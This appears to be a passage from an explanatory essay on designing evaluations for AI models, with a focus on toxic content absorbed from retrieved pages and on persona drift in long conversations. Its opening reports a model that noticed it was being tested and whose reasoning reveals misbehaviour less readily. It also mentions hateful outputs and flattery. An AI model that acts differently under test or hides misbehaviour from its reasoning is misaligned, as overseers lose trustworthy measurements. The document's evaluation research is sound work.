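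Replaying real work makes a test more convincing to a model, but the model may still suspect that it is being tested. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of evaluation in 9.6% of the replayed coding tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. This supports the comparison, but the exclusion removes only tasks in which a model wrote down its suspicion. OpenAI also found that Astra's written reasoning is less likely than its predecessor's to reveal misbehaviour.

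*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) examines 37 open models from seven families. It separates the questions of whether a model detects a test, whether detection changes its behaviour, and whether it is really aware of the test or only reacting to the format. It argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness they measure.

Format is a particular problem for identity questions. *ContextEcho* introduces each one by telling the model to set the coding task aside for a brief, unrelated question, which few programmers would do in the middle of their work. The model gets the same introduction after meaningless filler, so the wording alone can't explain why its answers differ between filler and real sessions, though it could still affect the answers in both.

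### One regime or two

Most of the work in testing a long conversation is producing it. Grading the transcript for a second failure takes little extra work, and can be done later. Adler, for example, was able to run OpenAI's classifiers on Brooks's conversations months after they ended. Grading the same transcripts for both failures also lets evaluators measure how often the two occur together. Grok's posts of July 8, 2025 contained both hateful text and a new name, and two teams with separate tests might each have recorded only one of the two. These are good reasons to use the same scenarios and graders for both failures.

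One reason to test the two failures separately is that they require different samples. A test for absorbed toxicity needs many towns, languages and kinds of abuse, but each conversation can be short. A test for persona instability needs long conversations on subjects that tend to move a model out of character, and adding a short chat about another town contributes almost nothing. The controls also differ, since the toxicity test has to vary the offending text and the persona test has to vary the conversation history.

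The two failures also need different pass criteria. Nearly any slur a travel assistant volunteers is a failure, but whether a change of manner is one depends on what the operator wants. In *ContextEcho*, the same histories that made models drift also made their tool calls more accurate when they continued the same task, probably because the task details were still in their context. An operator who cares only about the code may not mind the drift. Averaging the two scores would also mislead. The sarcastic characters that mellowed over 100 turns would do badly on stability and well on harm, Gemini's would do the opposite, and both might get the same middling average.

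These arguments show that a developer needs two sets of controls and two verdicts. They don't show that it needs two sets of simulated users, graders and software. A combined design for Milo could vary the history and the retrieved page independently. Half of the conversations would be new, and half would already contain 20 turns about a divorce. All would end with the same question about the district, and the search would return the forum page either with the word "vermin" or without it. One grader would look for copied abuse in the last reply. Another would judge Milo's character from that reply and from identity questions on a copy. The results might look like this, with invented figures:

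| History | Page without "vermin" | Page with "vermin" |
|---|---|---|
| New chat | 0% abusive, 1% out of character | 4% abusive, 1% out of character |
| 20 turns about a divorce | 0% abusive, 12% out of character | 10% abusive, 12% out of character |

In this example, the page causes the abuse and the long conversation causes the change of character, but Milo repeats the abuse more than twice as often when both are present. A tester who ran two separate tests, one with abusive pages in new chats and the other with clean pages in long conversations, would have measured the 4% rate of abuse and the 12% rate of character change but missed the 10% rate of abuse when the two are combined. With the combined results, the tester could check whether the extra abuse came mainly from replies that were out of character. Another group of conversations, with 20 turns about train times, would show whether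 the topic of divorce or the length of the conversation was responsible.

The design works less well for some of the other cases. It would reveal Paul's fault only if the conversations ran through the real software and resumed existing sessions. GPT-4o's flattery was there from the start, so graders would miss it if they compared late replies only with early ones. To catch it, they would need a written description of the intended persona or an earlier version of the model for comparison.

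The design would also miss a slur the model had learned in pretraining for the people of one town, unless the tester happened to ask about that town. If the slur appears in 1 of 2,000 replies, even 3,000 new chats about that town have only a 78% chance of showing it. The design therefore needs a second sampling regime, with a large set of short prompts on many subjects that testers can grade for toxicity alone.

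The travel company would still have to set a separate limit for each failure before running the test. It might allow no copied abuse in 3,000 short chats and a change of character in at most 1% of long ones. Milo would have to meet both limits, so polite replies in short chats could not make up for an invented marriage in a long one.
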